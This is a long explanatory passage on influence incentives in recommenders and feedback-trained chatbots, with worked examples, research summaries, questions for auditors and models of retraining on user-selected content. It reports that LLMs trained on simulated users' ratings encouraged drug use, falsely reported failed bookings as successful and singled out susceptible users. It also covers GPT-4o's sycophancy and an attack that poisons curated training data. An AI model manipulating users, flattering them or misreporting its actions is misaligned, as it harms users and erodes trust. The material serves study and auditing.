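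Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the system with Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much future reward each action leads to. For roughly the first quarter of the session, the system recommended centrist and left-wing articles to left-wing users, whose clicks showed which kind of user they were. In the second quarter it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped, while the centrist user got articles close to their initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with users who were not included in the training.

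Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into their experiment. They based it on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they simplified it heavily. The experiment shows that a standard method will find and use such an effect where one exists.

A crude alternative earned similar rewards by recommending the first ten articles at random and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising plan even though a simpler policy did about as well. It may also mean that a company could give up tampering and lose little reward. But the random phase would have polarised some users by accident, which probably raised the alternative's score.

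### What a longer or shorter horizon changes

The system in that simulation counted a click in the last round almost as heavily as one in the first. One possible remedy is to shorten the optimisation horizon, how far ahead a system counts rewards when it chooses an action. Carroll and colleagues analyse the effect of this change in the decision process they used for Bob and his conspiracy videos.

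They define a policy as influencing a person if it makes the likely course of her cognitive states differ from what it would be if the system did nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every one of its best policies influences her. If at least one of the best policies does not, there is no incentive, although a careless designer might still end up with a policy that influences her.

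Carroll and colleagues consider a case where a particular action permanently switches a person from one set of preferences to another. Suppose the system scores each step by the person's preferences at the time, and its long-run reward per step is higher after the switch than it could ever be without it. They prove that every optimal policy then makes the switch if the horizon is long enough. This holds however small the advantage is, because the reward lost in switching her is fixed while the gain keeps accumulating.

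Showing Ines the ten gossip videos loses the system 10 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 3 plays. Each later video gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 plays, so the plan recovers the loss by the eighteenth video. If the gain were only 0.01 plays per video, recovering the loss would take 300 later videos, but the plan would still come out ahead eventually. Given enough videos, the system therefore benefits from any change in her tastes that raises plays per video, even slightly. Such a change probably exists, since it would be a coincidence if Ines's present tastes were already the ones that yield the most plays of any a feed could give her.

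The result assumes that the change is permanent, but Ines may tire of gossip. It also counts distant rewards in full, while many systems discount them. If each video counts 99.9% as much as the one before, all the videos she will ever watch count for at most 1,000 present ones. A gain of 0.001 plays per video would then add up to at most 1 play, too little to make up for a loss of 3.

Shortening the horizon removes the incentive to convert Ines slowly, but some kinds of influence take only one step. Suppose a clickbait video has a 90% chance of a play, but it disappoints her and she trusts the feed less, so she plays only 40% of her usual videos afterwards. The table compares expected plays under three fixed plans.

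| Videos counted | Usual videos | Gossip throughout | One clickbait video, then usual videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | **0.9** |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 | **1.7** |
| 10 | **5.0** | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | **20.0** | 12.5 |

A system that counts one or three videos serves the clickbait, because most of the loss of trust comes after those videos. A system that counts 30 converts her. A system that counts ten does neither, but a company could not rely on finding such a number, because the losses and gains differ between users and topics.

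Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of a longer horizon that explain this pattern. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It gives slow influence time to make up for reward lost early on. It also means that delayed harms are counted, as long as they eventually affect the reward.

### Short-sighted training inside a longer selection

A system may not be short-sighted even if its code sets the horizon to one step. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, note that a recommender can become more accurate by changing its users as well as by predicting them better. It may change which users remain as well as what they like, since losing the users it predicts badly also raises its accuracy.

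Krueger and colleagues use "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a system causes in its own input data, and they don't regard it as bad in itself. For example, a collision alarm that works will change the traffic data it learns from, because drivers will crash less. The shift is a problem when a designer wants a system to make better predictions and the system changes its users instead.

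In their terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learning method would not learn the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and experience, and revealed if it would. Many systems are safe only because their training hides an incentive that is still present, so a seemingly harmless change to the training can reveal it.

They tested this with a small game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a full point to the next round, so, like the early gossip videos, it sacrifices reward now for more later. Always cooperating earns 0 per round, and always defecting earns −0.5. A learner that counts only the present round should still defect, and ordinary short-sighted learners did.

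Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Each copy was as short-sighted as before, but in large populations the copies often cooperated. Those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the selection kept and multiplied them. In three runs out of five, one short-sighted method kept cooperating even without this selection. It repeated its previous move most of the time, so it attributed the bonus from its earlier cooperation to its present cooperation.

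A toy news recommender was designed so that users grew more interested in whatever topic it put on top, and used the service less if the top article didn't suit them. Selection among 20 copies made the recommender accurate sooner. It also produced a larger shift in users' interests and a faster change in who used the service. At the same level of accuracy, the shift was larger with selection than without it only once accuracy passed 60%, which suggests that weak systems cannot take advantage of the incentive to change their users.

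To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners among parallel copies of the environment, so that a learner that accepted worse results at first to change one copy would have moved to another before the benefit arrived. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news recommender.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a ranking on different groups of users for a few weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. If each version keeps the same users throughout, a version that slowly makes its users easier to please can gain engagement from that change before the test ends, even if its formula is based only on the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test selection by people, but the mechanism they identified doesn't require the selection to be automated.

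### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Users usually rate a chatbot one reply at a time, so chatbots can be used to test influence over short horizons. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users in conversations of one or two turns and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, trained the model on both groups, and repeated the process with the new model.

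They used four settings:

- A user in a therapy-like chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rates the model well for supporting it.
- A user asks for a booking, the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the failure.
- A user is unsure whether to try something risky, and later ratings rise if the user tries it and enjoys it.
- A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion.

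Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use and violence, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the drawbacks of risky choices and agreed with extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible and had the rest reward sound advice. The trained model still encouraged the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate replies. Encouraging everyone would have lowered the ratings from the other 98%, so the model could score highest only by telling the two groups apart, which it could do from the users' background information. The description of the susceptible users implied that they were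 gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint.

The attempted fixes did not work reliably. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model began to cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training, and showed none when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the test scores, but the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting continued.

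Williams and colleagues describe most of this behavior as feedback gaming, because the model exploited weaknesses the users already had and did not need to change their preferences. Risky choices come closest to an influence incentive, because the model received more reward by changing what the user decided to do. Exploratory training over up to ten turns did not clearly increase harm, but it was unstable, so it is weak evidence of what a better long-horizon method would do. The rates of harm are also poor estimates for real chatbots, because the users were simulated, the booking tool always failed, and risky choices always turned out well.

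A related fault reached real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check.

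The update had done well in the company's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests that the company used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and it went ahead because the users had responded well. It completed the release on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

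The episode shows that ratings and trials with real users can favour a model that its maker judges, within days, to be bad for them. It does not show that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were the cause, because several changes arrived together and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It also does not show that users' preferences changed, since people may have liked agreeable replies from the start.

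In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Under the horizon analysis, this is a sensible remedy for flattery that people come to resent, just as a longer horizon discourages clickbait. But someone who depends on a flattering chatbot may report high satisfaction for years, and a system that counts those years gains more by making her dependent.

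### How much of the flattery comes from feedback

Researchers disagreed in 2026 about how far feedback causes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in human feedback can lead training to favour agreement over accuracy. It finds that bias in the reward predicts which way a model's behaviour shifts.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training to find where sycophancy originates. After learning from example answers, and before training on preferences between replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the largest increases came later, in a final stage that rewarded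 verifiably correct answers. During that stage, the OLMo 3 model's score on a test of agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

This is good evidence against blaming human preferences for everything, but the kind of training that OpenAI described could still be at fault. Yang and colleagues studied training on sets of preferred and rejected replies, and a system that repeatedly retrains on its own users' ratings has more opportunity to adapt to those users.

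Whether raters favour agreeable replies seems to depend heavily on the source of the ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three sets of human judgements in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users choose between two replies, the winner was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of pairs and less agreeable in 19.8%. In Community Alignment, which sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. When the user had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, agreeable replies had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

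Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before the question raised the rate at which 14 models agreed inappropriately by about 7 percentage points on average, without any further training. Together with the results from Williams and colleagues, this suggests that personal information increases agreement immediately and that models can learn to use it to single people out during later training.

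### Are deployed recommenders too short-sighted for this to matter?

One possible objection is that real feeds don't plan ahead. The ranking formula that X published supports this, because it has no term for how a post changes the reader's tastes. A formula like that can't trade ten videos watched now for twenty watched later.

But companies have reported work on longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored them, partly to avoid clickbait. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's 2018 description of Horizon, its applied reinforcement learning platform, and its 2020 paper on using reinforcement learning to control how often a product delivers content. They also report that researchers have got much more engagement from reinforcement learning than from methods that don't look ahead, which gives companies a commercial reason to adopt it. OpenAI has publicly made long-term satisfaction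 a goal for chatbots.

These publications show real interest in long-horizon training, but they do not establish how many main feeds use it, how far ahead those systems count rewards, or whether any of them has learned to gain by changing its users. Kasirzadeh and Evans, Krueger and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues all used simulated users, and their simulations already contained the weaknesses that the systems exploited.

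The objection also relies too heavily on the formula. If a company chooses the formula's weights by watching which version brings people back over a month, its horizon is a month, whatever the formula contains. A short horizon protects Ines only from plans that work slowly, so she is still exposed to clickbait and flattery.

Influence incentives are probably common, because they require only that some users would be more profitable with different tastes. Whether a given system acts on them depends on its training and has to be checked case by case.

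### Questions for an auditor to ask

1. What does the score add up, and over what period? The auditor should ask for the discount factor as well as the list of rewarded behaviours. A factor of 0.999 per recommendation gives a horizon of very roughly 1,000 recommendations, and a factor of 0 gives a horizon of one.

2. Do responses from people whom the system may already have changed count towards the score? If next month's clicks count, a change in taste that produces more of them will raise the score. If only the next click counts, the auditor should look for clickbait and flattery instead.

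3. Who or what chooses between versions, and after how long? This includes automatic selection, trials on live users and decisions by managers. The auditor should find out whether each version keeps the same users throughout, and whether the results include people who left.

4. Would the same training produce different recommendations if users could not change? The company can train two copies in a simulator, one with users who respond to exposure and one with users whose tastes are fixed, and compare what the copies recommend in identical situations. A difference indicates that the system exploits its influence, though only on the simulator's assumptions about people. It is worth knowing this before adding a penalty for induced shifts.

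5. Does the system accept losses early on that pay off later? In the logs, this would look like runs of content that the system itself expected the person to skip, followed by unusually high engagement with something else. Ordinary exploration also produces unpopular recommendations, so the auditor should compare these runs with a group of users who received random ones.

6. What can the system infer about how susceptible a person is? The auditor should list the personal data that the model receives, including remembered conversations, and test whether its behaviour changes when only those details change.

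7. Which interactions earn the highest scores? Averages and public tests can miss harm to 2% of users. Someone should read the best-rated conversations and sessions from small groups, drawn from the same data that the company trains on.

8. What evidence would stop a launch when the score looks good? After withdrawing its update, OpenAI committed itself to blocking launches on the basis of qualitative warnings even when trials with users look favourable. An auditor can ask any company for the last time it did so.

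## Modelling retraining on content that users select

A company could fill a feed with videos from its own generative model and retrain that model every month on the videos people choose. The models below keep people's tastes fixed, so any change in the feed comes from generation, selection and retraining.

### Model collapse without selection

A model that retrains on its own output can get worse even if nobody selects which outputs it trains on. Suppose that 1% of a model's videos are about bookbinding, and the company trains the next model on 100 of its videos, drawn at random. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 shows any bookbinding. In that case, if each new model reproduces its training mix exactly, neither the next model nor its successors will ever make a bookbinding video. Rare topics are more likely than common ones to be lost this way, and they disappear one by one as retraining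 continues.

Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought it to wide attention. According to *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), the 2023 version of that work distinguished early collapse, when a model loses the rare cases, from late collapse, when it blurs different kinds of content together and its output barely resembles the original data. In one mathematical example, a program fits a bell curve to some data, draws new data from the curve, fits another curve to the new data, and repeats the process. The curve gets narrower, and its centre drifts further from where it started. In an experiment, a small language model trained repeatedly on its own text. Its error on real text rose at first, then levelled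 off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

The bell-curve example discards all earlier data after each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) instead kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Gerstgrasser's team concluded that accumulating data this way avoids collapse rather than just delaying it.

That finding did not settle the debate, partly because researchers mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising. The original study called this collapse because it counted any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because they counted only error that grows without limit.

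Later work has narrowed the claims on both sides. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models are mathematically well behaved, but that some models collapse badly even when data accumulates. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable when training uses only synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. A model can stop improving without getting worse, so this is consistent with the finding about accumulation. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data each round keeps, and how the size of the training set changes.

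Developers don't delete their old data, so the prediction that models will become useless as the web fills with generated text looks weak. The loss of rare content is a more serious risk, as Schaeffer and colleagues also say. But their argument against alarm concerns the first, largest stage of training, which uses text from across the web. A company that retrains a video model each month on only the latest month's output is closer to the bell-curve example.

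### What happens when users pick

Selection removes content systematically, unlike random sampling, which loses it by chance. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when models are repeatedly retrained on content that users select. They were considering services such as the image generator Midjourney, which offers four images for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, which other developers can train on.

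In their model, as in the earlier example with restoration and cooking videos, each new generator trains only on users' picks, but a user now chooses one of K random outputs. Each output x has a reward r(x), which represents how strongly it attracts the user's choice:

probability of picking x = e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over the K outputs)

If restoration videos have a reward 0.2 higher than cooking videos, a user who sees one of each picks restoration 55% of the time. If the next generator reproduces the picks exactly, the new share of each output is its old share p_t(x) multiplied by a factor H(x):

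p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × H(x)

H(x) = expected value of K e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + sum of e^r over the K − 1 other outputs on offer)

In each round, an output's share is multiplied by H, which can never exceed K, the number of outputs a user chooses between. With two outputs, each can at most double its share in a round, so showing fewer options slows the loop.

As K grows, the average of e^r over the options on offer approaches its average over everything the generator makes. The update becomes

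p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r under p_t)

Let w stand for e^r, an output's selection weight. The new average of w is then the old average of w² divided by the old average of w. Since the average of w² equals the variance plus the square of the average,

new average of w = old average of w + (variance of w / old average of w)

The average therefore rises whenever outputs differ in how attractive they are, and it rises faster when they differ more. For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the increase is at least

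((K − 1) / K) × (variance of w / w*)

where w* is the highest weight that the first generator's outputs reach. The result is usually summarised as reward rising in proportion to its variance. More precisely, it gives a minimum increase, and it applies to e^r, not to r itself. The average must eventually approach w*, and the variance must fall to zero.

When users choose among very many videos, each round multiplies the odds of restoration against cooking by e^0.2, or about 1.22. If the two start with equal shares of the output, the odds after 10 rounds are about 7.4 to 1, so restoration has 88%. After 20 rounds the odds are about 55 to 1, and restoration has 98%. The table also gives results for users who choose between two or four videos at a time.

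| Rounds of retraining | Restoration's share, K = 2 | K = 4 | Very large K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 62% | 68% | 73% |
| 10 | 73% | 82% | 88% |
| 20 | 88% | 95% | 98% |

With very many options, the average weight rises by about 0.011 in the first round but by only 0.0007 in the twenty-first. By then nearly everything on offer is restoration, so the options users choose from are almost all alike.

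The winning topic still takes over if it starts with a low share, but it takes longer. If restoration began at 1% of the output, it would reach half after 23 rounds and 99% after 46. But a topic that the first generator never produced stays at zero, even if people would have loved it.

Some variety can survive if different outputs tie for the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the first generator sometimes produces outputs with the highest reward, the loop converges to only those outputs, in their original proportions. For example, if axe restoration and clock restoration tie for the highest reward, and the first generator made twice as many axe videos, the final one does too. But the tie must be exact, because even a tiny gap in reward compounds every round.

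The experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as planes, cats and trucks. The simulated user was a program that classifies pictures. When it rewarded pictures that looked like planes, the generator was making almost only planes within ten rounds. In another test, it rewarded any picture it could classify confidently. The mix of classes still became more and more unequal, because the program classifies some classes more confidently than others. A selection rule that seems neutral between topics can therefore favour some of them.

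### A hidden version of training on human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a common way to make chatbots more helpful. A company collects people's comparisons between replies and trains a reward model to predict them. It then adjusts the chatbot to score well on that reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot it started with:

maximise (average reward) − β × (divergence from the starting model)

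The best solution gives each output x a probability proportional to p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β), where p_0 is the starting model. A high β therefore keeps the chatbot close to p_0.

When users pick from very many options, t rounds of retraining on their picks give each output a probability proportional to p_0(x) × e^(t × r(x)). RLHF with a KL penalty of weight β has the optimum p_0(x) × e^(r(x)/β), up to normalisation, so the two are the same when β = 1/t. Ten rounds of retraining are therefore equivalent to RLHF with β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds to β = 0.01.

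Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because the retraining company never estimates a reward and never uses the outputs that users rejected. The connection matters in practice because engineers using RLHF choose β, and so decide how far the model can move, whereas in the retraining loop β falls with every round without anyone deciding to relax the penalty.

### How much reference data helps

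Companies can also mix reference data into each round. Suppose half of all reference videos are restoration and half are cooking, the reward gap is still 0.2, and users choose from very many options. The loop then settles at a mix that depends on the synthetic share η, the fraction of each training round that consists of curated generated content:

| Synthetic share η | Restoration's final share |
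|---|---|
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 97% |
| 100% | 100% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. With some reference data in every round, the average of e^r stays above its level in the reference data. They also bound how far the generator can move from the reference data when η is below 1/K, or 25% with four options. This condition is conservative, since the table shows a mild result at 50% even with unlimited options. On CIFAR-10, where curated images made up a third of the training data, the ten classes kept roughly equal shares while the reward rose and then levelled off.

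But reference data pulls the loop towards whatever people made before, which may not be what anyone would endorse. If the reference videos are mostly gossip because gossip did well on an older feed, adding more of them will preserve that bias.

### When people click one thing and endorse another

Suppose people pick restoration videos slightly more often but, on reflection, would rather the feed showed cooking. The update formula doesn't include endorsement, so the numbers don't change. Restoration still reaches 88% after ten rounds and 98% after twenty, while the share of videos that people endorse falls from 50% to 12% and then 2%. The "human preferences" in the title of Ferbach and colleagues' paper are therefore the preferences people express when they select, and the theorem would hold even if everybody regretted the result.

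The same algebra shows when endorsement rises and when it falls. Let u(x) be how much people endorse output x. With very many options,

new average of u = old average of u + (covariance of u and w / old average of w)

The covariance is positive if the outputs that people pick more often also tend to be the ones they endorse. In that case a round of retraining improves the feed.

Improvement in early rounds does not guarantee a good outcome, however, because the covariance can change sign as the mix changes. In an invented example, a generator starts with 50% dull videos, 49% good restoration videos and 1% clickbait. Their selection weights are 1, 1.4 and 1.5. On reflection, people rate the restoration videos 10 out of 10 and the others 0.

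| Rounds | Good restoration | Clickbait | Average endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 93% | 4% | 9.3 |
| 50 | 61% | 39% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 5% | 95% | 0.5 |

For the first ten rounds, selection mainly removes the dull videos, and both clicks and endorsement go up. Once they are gone, only good videos and slightly more tempting ones remain, and selection favours the tempting ones. A company that surveyed its users after ten rounds would find that retraining on clicks had nearly doubled their satisfaction, and might reasonably decide to continue.

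The outcome also depends on who selects the content. If the selectors' tastes differ from the wider public's, the loop converges on what the selectors prefer. Ferbach and colleagues note that the ratings behind one widely used image dataset came from a group that was mostly Western, educated and well off, and they suspect a similar bias in JourneyDB.

### When the company selects as well

Users rarely have the only say. A company filters a model's outputs before training on them, for safety, quality or profit, and the public then decides which of the released outputs to share. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, model this as a loop with two curators:

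1. The company picks from a pool of outputs according to its own reward.
2. It trains the next model on its picks.
3. The public picks from the new model's outputs according to a different reward.
4. The public's picks join the dataset from which later pools come.

The long-run outcome depends on whether the company's favourite outputs overlap with the public's. The following cases are invented, and topics listed together tie for favourite.

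| Company's favourites | Public's favourites | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration | Restoration | Restoration |
| Restoration, cooking | Cooking, gossip | Cooking |
| Restoration, cooking | Gossip, with cooking next | Cooking |

In the top row, the company and the public agree completely, and everything except their shared favourites disappears exponentially fast. Falahati and colleagues call this the consensus trap, because closer agreement leads to less variety. In the middle row, only the favourites they have in common survive, so restoration and gossip both vanish, although each was a joint favourite of the company or the public. In the bottom row, they have no favourites in common. The public only chooses among the company's favourites, so gossip vanishes even though the public likes it best.

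The company's power in the paper's setup depends on how its selections enter training. In the simplified update equation, the next model depends only on what the company selects. The public can affect later models only through the dataset the company selects from, but the equation approximates that dataset by the model's own output. Taken literally, the equation would therefore give the public no influence over later models.

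A different arrangement could give the public as much power as the company. Suppose the company picks first, from very many options, and the public's picks from that selection are the only training data. The two selection weights then multiply. If the company favours restoration by a factor of 1.22 and the public favours cooking by the same factor, the effects cancel and the mix never changes. Their relative power depends on whether the public's choices reach the training data at full strength, and going first does not in itself give the company more power.

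### The impossibility theorem

Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the company's favourites and the public's are not identical, their kind of loop cannot have all of these properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that only the company likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep some share of the total for ever.
- Symmetric influence: swapping the company's preferences with the public's would not change the final outcome.
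- Independence from the start: any two initial models that can produce every output lead to the same final outcome.

They conclude that a designer has to accept less variety, unequal power or an outcome that depends on history.

The theorem assumes that both curators choose by the same rule as in the model of Ferbach and colleagues, that their preferences never change, and that every new model reproduces its training target perfectly. It also assumes that generated content eventually far outweighs the original dataset. This last assumption matters most in practice. In the reference-data table, cooking kept 45% of the output indefinitely when half of each training round came from outside the loop, and the starting mix did not affect where the loop settled. The theorem does not apply to a company that keeps adding reference data or reserves places for particular kinds of content. But somebody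 must then choose the reference data or the quotas, so whose preferences count depends on that choice.

The experiments give the theorem limited support. In a simulation with points on a plane, the outcomes matched the predictions. In another, the language model GPT-2 learned to write sentences of the length that a simulated company and a simulated public preferred. When their preferences conflicted, the average sentence length settled at about four words. The paper gives the company's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and the result fits the theorem only if the second range is correct.

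### Hostile pickers

The same paper includes a proof that neither the company nor the public can get a result it likes better by misstating its preferences. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, instead consider a company that wants a rival's model to fail. It pays people to pick bad outputs on the rival's platform so that the model learns from those choices.

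In their model, malicious users make a fraction φ of the picks, choosing by a reward of their own. The effect depends on the covariance between their selection weights and those of honest users. If it is positive, the average of honest users' e^r still rises, so careless or mildly odd picks do not prevent improvement. If it is negative, the rise is no longer guaranteed, and the average may fall or oscillate.

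A small group of users can change which content takes over if honest users have only a weak preference. Suppose people choose between a restoration video and a cooking video, and honest users pick restoration 55% of the time. If 10% of users always pick cooking, restoration is chosen only 90% × 55% = 49.5% of the time, and cooking slowly takes over. This happens whenever the group is larger than about 9% of users. Cooking enthusiasts would have the same effect as malicious users, and so would a few accounts that click far more than everyone else.

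Wei and Zhang tested an attack on CIFAR-10. The simulated users ranked the classes in a fixed order, with planes first and trucks last. The attacker learned these preferences from its own customers and reversed 20% of the recorded choices, selecting the reversals that would do the most damage without making the data look obviously abnormal. Without an attack, the generator made more and more planes. When the researchers reversed 20% of choices at random, it still made a reasonable share of planes and cars, although results varied a lot between runs. Under the targeted attack, it ended up making mostly horses, ships and trucks, the three classes users liked least.

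The pictures did not get noticeably worse, so a company that checked only image quality would have missed the attack. Adding real data moved the mix towards the real data's but did not restore what users preferred. Filtering out unusual choices might catch some attackers, but Wei and Zhang warn that it could also remove the genuine preferences of minorities.

The attack may be harder in practice. The attacker needs customers with the same tastes as its rival's, and the experiments assumed that it knew how many of its false choices would reach the training data. The proofs also assume that each retraining finds the best possible fit.

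### Models that learn from each other's picks

Well-meant selection can also do harm when several models train on each other's outputs. A company that collects training data from the web will pick up content that users of other services selected for other purposes. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) models two generators that each train on real data, their own outputs and the other's outputs, some of it selected by users. If each round of training contains enough real data, both generators stabilise.

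When a generator learns only from its own outputs, a larger share of curated data brings it closer to its users' preferences. With two linked generators, this does not always hold. In one simulation, increasing the curated share for one generator improved both when the link between them was weak. When the link was strong, the same change improved the first generator for its users but made the second worse for its own, which the first generator's company would have missed if it measured only its own model.

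### When a reward model does the picking

Companies often replace most human choices with a reward model's predictions, because predictions are much cheaper. A generator can then learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly. To correct this, many companies use iterated RLHF, in which they collect new human comparisons of the latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them before training the generator again.

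*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that retraining a reward model on the generator's new outputs can fail to correct the reward model's errors. The usual method updates the generator as if the reward model were fixed, so the generator keeps moving towards whatever the current reward model overrates. The next reward model learns from those outputs, and its errors can persist or get worse. The paper calls this alignment collapse. Unlike ordinary model collapse, which comes from a gradual loss of information, it comes from optimising against a flawed score. In the paper's small simulations, it was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences.

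Their remedy is to make the generator take the next retraining into account. In a simplified version, each output's score gets a correction:

correction = −(predicted reward − true reward) × sensitivity

Sensitivity measures how far retraining on an output would move the reward model's prediction for it. The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. The true reward is unknown in practice, so a version that takes less compute compares the reward model's predictions before and after its latest retraining. If the prediction for an output has just fallen, the reward model was probably overrating it.

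Gauthier and colleagues tested both versions on a small, one-billion-parameter language model. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight replies and learned from one selected by a score. Another language model compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat standard training 63% of the time. The version without that access won 55% of the time, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. A company could use only this second version, and its advantage over standard training is small. The experiment was also small, and it used a language model in place of the people whose preferences the replies were meant to satisfy.

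Looking ahead helps in this experiment because the judge's preferences are fixed. The generator's outputs can change the reward model, but the judge keeps correcting it according to the same preferences. When the judges are people whose tastes can change, as with Ines and the gossip videos, a system that looks ahead may do better by changing their tastes.

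## Modelling preferences and generated content that change together

The retraining models kept people's tastes fixed while the content changed, and the models of changing tastes had people respond to human-made content. A 2026 model by Wei and colleagues combines the two approaches, so that users' choices train the next generator and its output then shifts users' preferences towards that output.

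### The two update rules

Let p_t(x) be the share of item x in the generator's output in round t. An item can be a single video or a whole category, such as restoration. Each item has a list of features φ(x), scaled to length 1. The users as a group have a preference w_t, a list of the same kind whose length is at most 1. The product of the two lists is the item's reward, which runs from −1 to 1:

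r_t(x) = w_t · φ(x)

Users choose among K outputs by the same rule as in the model of Ferbach and colleagues, except that the reward is multiplied by a number τ. A higher τ makes users more likely to pick the outputs with higher rewards. For example, when users choose between two outputs whose rewards differ by 0.2, raising τ from 1 to 5 means they pick the better one 73% of the time instead of 55%.

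The company then retrains the generator on a mixture of reference data and users' picks:

p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p_t(x) × H_t(x)

Here p_ref(x) is the share of item x in the reference data, η is the synthetic share, and H_t(x) is the factor by which users' selection multiplies the item's share. When users choose from very many options,

H_t(x) = e^(τ r_t(x)) / (average of e^(τ r_t) under p_t)

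Finally, people's preferences move towards what the new generator makes:

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) × w_t + β × φ̄(p_{t+1})

φ̄(p_{t+1}) is the average feature list of the new output, and β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of the distance that preferences move in a round. (The paper adds a step that shortens w if it grows longer than 1, but under this rule it never does.)

The preference rule is much like the one in the two-topic example, where Ines's interest moved a tenth of the way towards her feed. In that example a fixed formula determined the feed from her current interest, but here the feed also depends on everything users picked in earlier rounds.

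### Two rounds by hand

Suppose a generator makes only restoration and cooking videos, in equal numbers, and the company adds no reference data, so η = 1. The two kinds share no features, so restoration is (1, 0) and cooking is (0, 1). Users slightly prefer restoration, with w = (0.6, 0.4). Let τ = 5 and β = 0.1, and let users choose from very many options.

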